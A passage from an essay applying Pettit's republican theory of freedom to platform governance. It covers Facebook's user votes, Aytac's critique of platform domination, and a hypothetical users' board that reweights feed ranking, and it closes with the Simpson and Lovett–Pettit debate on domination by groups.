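The threshold also gave people who supported Facebook's proposals a reason not to vote. Suppose 28% of users want to keep the old terms and 5% want the new ones. If both groups vote, turnout is 33% and Facebook has to keep the old terms. If the 5% abstain, turnout is only 28%, so the vote is advisory and Facebook can adopt the new terms.

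Facebook's growth also made the threshold harder to reach. The number of comments needed to trigger a vote stayed at 7,000, while the number of votes needed to bind the company rose from about 60 million to 300 million. By the end, users could easily force a vote but had almost no chance of reaching the turnout that would make it binding.

Facebook had a reason for requiring a high turnout. Without a threshold, the 589,141 people who wanted the old documents, about 0.06% of users, would have decided the terms for a billion others. People who vote on a website's terms are also unlikely to be typical users. A random sample of 1,000 users would have shown much better what users wanted, with a margin of error of about three percentage points.

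But a poor measure of users' opinions is no reason to let the company decide instead. By Pettit's standard, the scheme failed mainly because Facebook wrote the voting rules and could abolish them unless 300 million people objected within a week. If that many had voted, users might have gained real control over the terms, since Facebook had promised in its published policies to follow the vote and a court might have enforced that promise. Below the threshold, users had only as much influence as Facebook chose to allow. It did clarify some proposals in response to comments, including the one on sharing data with affiliates.

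In *The Facebook Site Governance Vote*, Schrage argued that regulators had since added "a new layer of accountability", citing audits of Facebook's privacy practices by American and Irish authorities. These outside checks were probably more effective than a vote in which hardly anyone took part. But Facebook's users could not direct the auditors, and privacy audits do not decide how a feed ranks posts.

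From the beginning, Facebook excluded decisions about its products from both commenting and voting. InternetNews' *Facebook Adopting New Usage Policies* noted that users had no vote on a recent home page redesign that many of them disliked. Even a binding vote on the terms would have left Facebook free to weight a long comment as heavily as thirty likes in 2018.

### Challenging decisions as well as voting

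In 2009, a protest group of 150,000 people got Facebook to withdraw its terms. In December 2012, nearly four times as many people voted against a change but failed to stop it. The protesters had no formal power, but Facebook was much smaller then and was facing bad publicity. Their success suggests that voting may not be the best way for users to control a company.

Pettit has long held that people need to challenge decisions as well as vote, a view he calls contestatory democracy. An election lets people choose who governs, but the winners may later ignore a minority or make a bad decision. Citizens therefore need to be able to dispute particular decisions in the courts, the media and the streets. They also need a forum where their complaints will be properly heard, and their access to it must not depend on the goodwill of the people they are complaining about.

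According to Pettit, repeated challenges also change how people argue. A minister who has to defend a decision in public must give reasons that other citizens could be expected to find relevant, rather than just say "I wanted to". Over time, people come to accept some reasons and reject others, and officials stop proposing things they could not defend. The public can control a government in this way without agreeing on every policy.

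In the 2026 paper, Pettit distinguishes three powers that citizens must constrain to stop a state from dominating them. Corralling power lets a state keep people inside its borders. Discriminatory power lets it treat similar people differently. Discretionary power lets it impose whatever laws it likes, even if they apply equally to everyone.

Platforms have rough equivalents. The difficulty of leaving keeps people on a platform, though much less firmly than a border keeps them in a country. Twitter used discriminatory power when it multiplied one man's score by 1,000. Setting how much a comment counts for all users alike is discretionary power, and a rule against special favours would not limit it.

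Under Pettit's tough-luck test, citizens have enough control if those who lose have good reason to blame bad luck rather than a hostile or indifferent will. Facebook's users had little reason to blame bad luck in December 2012, because the company had proposed the change, set the conditions for stopping it and declared that those conditions had not been met.

### Aytac's case against the platforms

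Pettit's model of democracy is for states, and he usually expects the state to protect people from private companies. The political theorist Ugur Aytac argues in *Digital Domination: Social Media and Contestatory Democracy* (2022) that social media doesn't fit this division. Platforms have "quasi-public" power, Aytac says, because they are private companies but can interfere with what people do as citizens. If citizens need public debate to control the state, and companies control that debate, relying on the state alone to control the companies is unsafe.

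Aytac thinks companies dominate citizens by moderating what they say. A platform's staff decide what counts as hate speech, a term that people reasonably interpret in different ways, and can remove a post or suspend its author. In 2020, for example, Twitter suspended the account of the Boston group Lawyers for Civil Rights after it posted support for Black Lives Matter. Aytac thinks citizens are dominated whether or not a particular decision is right, because they have no control over the people who make it.

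Aytac argues that companies also dominate citizens through ranking, even if they remove nothing. People can argue with their opponents patiently or fight them, and may sensibly choose differently on different subjects. Someone might want a careful discussion of euthanasia but refuse to treat racism as a respectable opinion. If a feed rewards hostility, patient discussion takes more time and effort. Aytac objects to feeds narrowing people's choices, so the objection would also apply to a feed that made it hard to join with allies against an opponent.

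The evidence for the second argument is mixed. Aytac relies partly on studies suggesting that engagement ranking surrounds people with others who agree with them, whereas Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter found the opposite. But the audit also found extra hostility, which could still make patient discussion harder.

Aytac distinguishes this power from that of newspaper owners, arguing that owners mainly control their journalists and that a newspaper can give some people more political influence than others without controlling what its readers say. A platform can hide a reader's own post from other people. This difference is real, but a newspaper that refuses to print anyone's letters about the library has some of the same power.

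Aytac's 2022 article considers several remedies, including breaking up monopolies, building non-profit platforms and letting users choose between many algorithms. Aytac has doubts about the last, because people who see different things may struggle to understand one another or act together. Aytac prefers collective control that leaves room for disagreement. The users in each political community would exercise this control, and anyone else who wanted a say could sign up. This rule is simple, but it would be hard on someone who avoids Facebook on principle and still has to live with the result of the library vote.

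In a later article, *Big Tech, Algorithmic Power, and Democratic Control* (2024), Aytac proposes giving boards of randomly selected citizens authority over the large platforms' algorithms. This would keep that authority away from both governments and companies. It would also avoid the low turnout that made Facebook's votes fail, since only the members of each board would have to take part.

### Forums that advise

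Meta has also tried random selection, but it kept the authority to decide. In December 2022 it and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together about 6,000 people from 32 countries online to discuss bullying in virtual reality. In October 2023 a second forum asked about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States how AI chatbots should behave. Participants read background material, talked in small groups, questioned experts and answered a survey before and after the discussions.

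These forums probably give a far better picture of what informed users think than Facebook's votes did. But Meta chose the subjects and could ignore the answers. In that respect, the forums give users less control than the 2009 scheme, under which Facebook at least promised to follow the result of a vote above a certain turnout. Neither forum was about how Meta ranks its feeds.

The company's Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts, can do more, because it can overrule Meta's decisions to remove or keep particular posts. Aytac objects that the board still depends on the goodwill of Meta's executives. Its members also don't represent users, and restoring a removed post does not change the weights that rank everyone else's posts.

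### A complaint about the library notice

To control a ranking objective together, users would need information about how it works, standing to object to it, a body that has to answer them, and a way to make the company change the weights. Suppose a law creates a users' board for each large platform, with 200 members chosen by lot from the country's users for one year. The board employs its own engineers, and the company can't dismiss the members or abolish the board.

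The neighbour complains that hardly any followers saw the notice about the library vote. The platform has to tell the neighbour that 14 of the 180 followers who opened the app before Thursday saw it, compared with about 80 for the neighbour's usual posts, and that the models predicted few comments. Without this information, the neighbour might have blamed the followers for not caring about libraries.

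The neighbour doesn't have to show that the platform broke the law or caused an injury. This gives them more standing than they would have before an American jury or under the DSA. The board can't hear every complaint separately, so its staff group similar ones. They find several hundred about council notices, and the board takes up the question.

The company then has thirty days to reply with reasons and data. It says that comments show people care about a post, and that changing the weight given to comments would reduce visits by 1%. The board doesn't have to accept this, but it can't dismiss it either, because users may have an interest in the company's revenue if that revenue pays for a free service. The board's engineers suggest leaving the existing weights alone and adding one for how likely a user is to say in a survey that a post was worth knowing about.

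The table shows three posts competing in one follower's feed. A like has a weight of 1 and a comment 8, and the board is considering a weight of 2 for "worth knowing".

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Chance of "worth knowing" | Score now | Score with the new weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A political quarrel | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| A comedian's joke | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
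| The library notice | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The notice moves from last place to first. It would overtake the quarrel at any weight above 1.52, so the board must decide how much importance to give to news that people want but don't discuss. The board then orders a trial, publishes the results and makes the new weight permanent. A court can fine the company if it doesn't comply.

The comedian, who has fallen from second place to third, also complains. The board hears the complaint but keeps the weight. The comedian may think the decision is stupid, but can see that the rule applies to everyone and that the board would have made the same choice if it had never heard of the comedian. This seems to pass the tough-luck test. The neighbour could also have lost without being dominated, if the board had heard the neighbour's complaint fairly and decided that users preferred the old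 ranking.

The procedure has drawbacks. The council voted on the library months before the board reached its decision, so the neighbour has helped only with future notices. Companies also test ranking changes constantly, and a board that had to approve each one would stop useful experiments. The board might do better to control the objective and the larger weights, and to check afterwards that smaller changes have not undermined them.

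Letting each reader choose their own feed would be quicker and would give them the weights they wanted, but it would not help the neighbour to reach anyone. How far one person's posts should reach depends on what many other people see, so it makes more sense to decide that collectively, although some readers will then get weights they dislike.

### Could the users become the master?

A board that can raise the library notice to the top of every feed could also bury it. If most users disliked a religious minority, they might welcome a rule that pushed its members' posts down the feed. This is a version of Simpson's objection that people strong enough to control the powerful could also dominate any individual.

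Simpson imagines a slave with three masters. Any two of them together could interfere with the slave, but none is strong enough to do it alone. At present all three are kind and have no wish to interfere. Simpson argues that the slave is still unfree, because only the masters' goodwill protects him, and Pettit says goodwill is never enough.

Pettit might say that three people who have made no plan together have no joint power yet. But his theory depends on the public having joint power without such a plan. Nobody can overthrow a government alone, and in a working democracy most people have made no plans to do so. Simpson says that if citizens can still check the state because they could act together, they can also attack any one of their number. If they can't check the state, it dominates them all. Simpson concludes that freedom always depends partly on other people's civic virtue, and so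 cannot be what Pettit says it is.

Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, agree that goodwill is not enough, but deny that every group that could act together already has the power to do so. In their example, a woman jogs through a park every evening, and any two people living nearby could successfully attack her together. Even if two of them secretly want to, they can't act as a pair until each knows what the other wants and both know of a way to do it. In a reasonably healthy society, they can't easily find out each other's wishes, because anyone who suggests the idea risks being shunned or reported.

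Lovett and Pettit call a group that already meets these conditions a "capable" team. Citizens can be capable of resisting their government if they know that others will support a protest and if organisations exist to lead it. This doesn't make them capable of attacking a particular neighbour. The habits that make them ready to defend the constitution should make them harder to recruit for persecution.

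This reply works well for the jogger but less well for the slave. Lovett and Pettit accept that three masters might easily reach an agreement, and that the slave would then have good reason to fear them. They classify this as a high probability of future domination rather than domination now. That distinction might matter little to the slave, who has to flatter all three masters either way.

*Freedom and Trust* (2019), a rejoinder, continued the argument. In 2026 Pettit restated the reply using his distinction between bodies that make plans and teams that only follow them. He compared the public to drivers, who together prevent collisions by following the rules of the road but have no similar plan for attacking cyclists. In the same way, he argued, citizens who can vote, protest and go to court have no plan for persecuting someone.

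Niko Kolodny objects that the public could harm a person just by no longer restraining the state. Pettit answers that having a plan to check the government does not give the public a plan to stop checking it, just as drivers who follow the rules of the road have no plan for everyone to abandon them at once.

On this reply, users' votes on a platform are fairly safe. In 2012, Facebook's users could keep the old documents or accept the new ones, and neither option let them single anyone out. Informal groups of users are more worrying, because the barriers that protect the jogger are much lower online. People who dislike the neighbour can find one another and agree in an afternoon to report every post the neighbour writes. If the platform automatically hides posts after enough reports, these people are already a capable team on Lovett and Pettit's definition, and they dominate the neighbour.

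The users' board is different because it would make plans. Much like the local council in Pettit's example, it would hear evidence, form judgments and decide what to do about new problems. His reply to Simpson therefore doesn't show that the board is safe. The board would need the same kinds of limits as a government, such as a ban on rules that name particular people and a right of appeal to an independent court. The court would have to look at a rule's effects as well as its wording, since a penalty on posts in a minority language could make a whole community's posts hard to find without naming anyone.

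Users would also have to care enough to defend the board. Lovett and Pettit admit that citizens may be unable to check their government if they are too indifferent to protest. Choosing members by lot solves the problem of turnout at the board's meetings, but it does not ensure that anyone would object if a company persuaded the legislature to abolish the board. When Facebook proposed to abolish its users' votes, about one user in 1,500 voted on the proposal.
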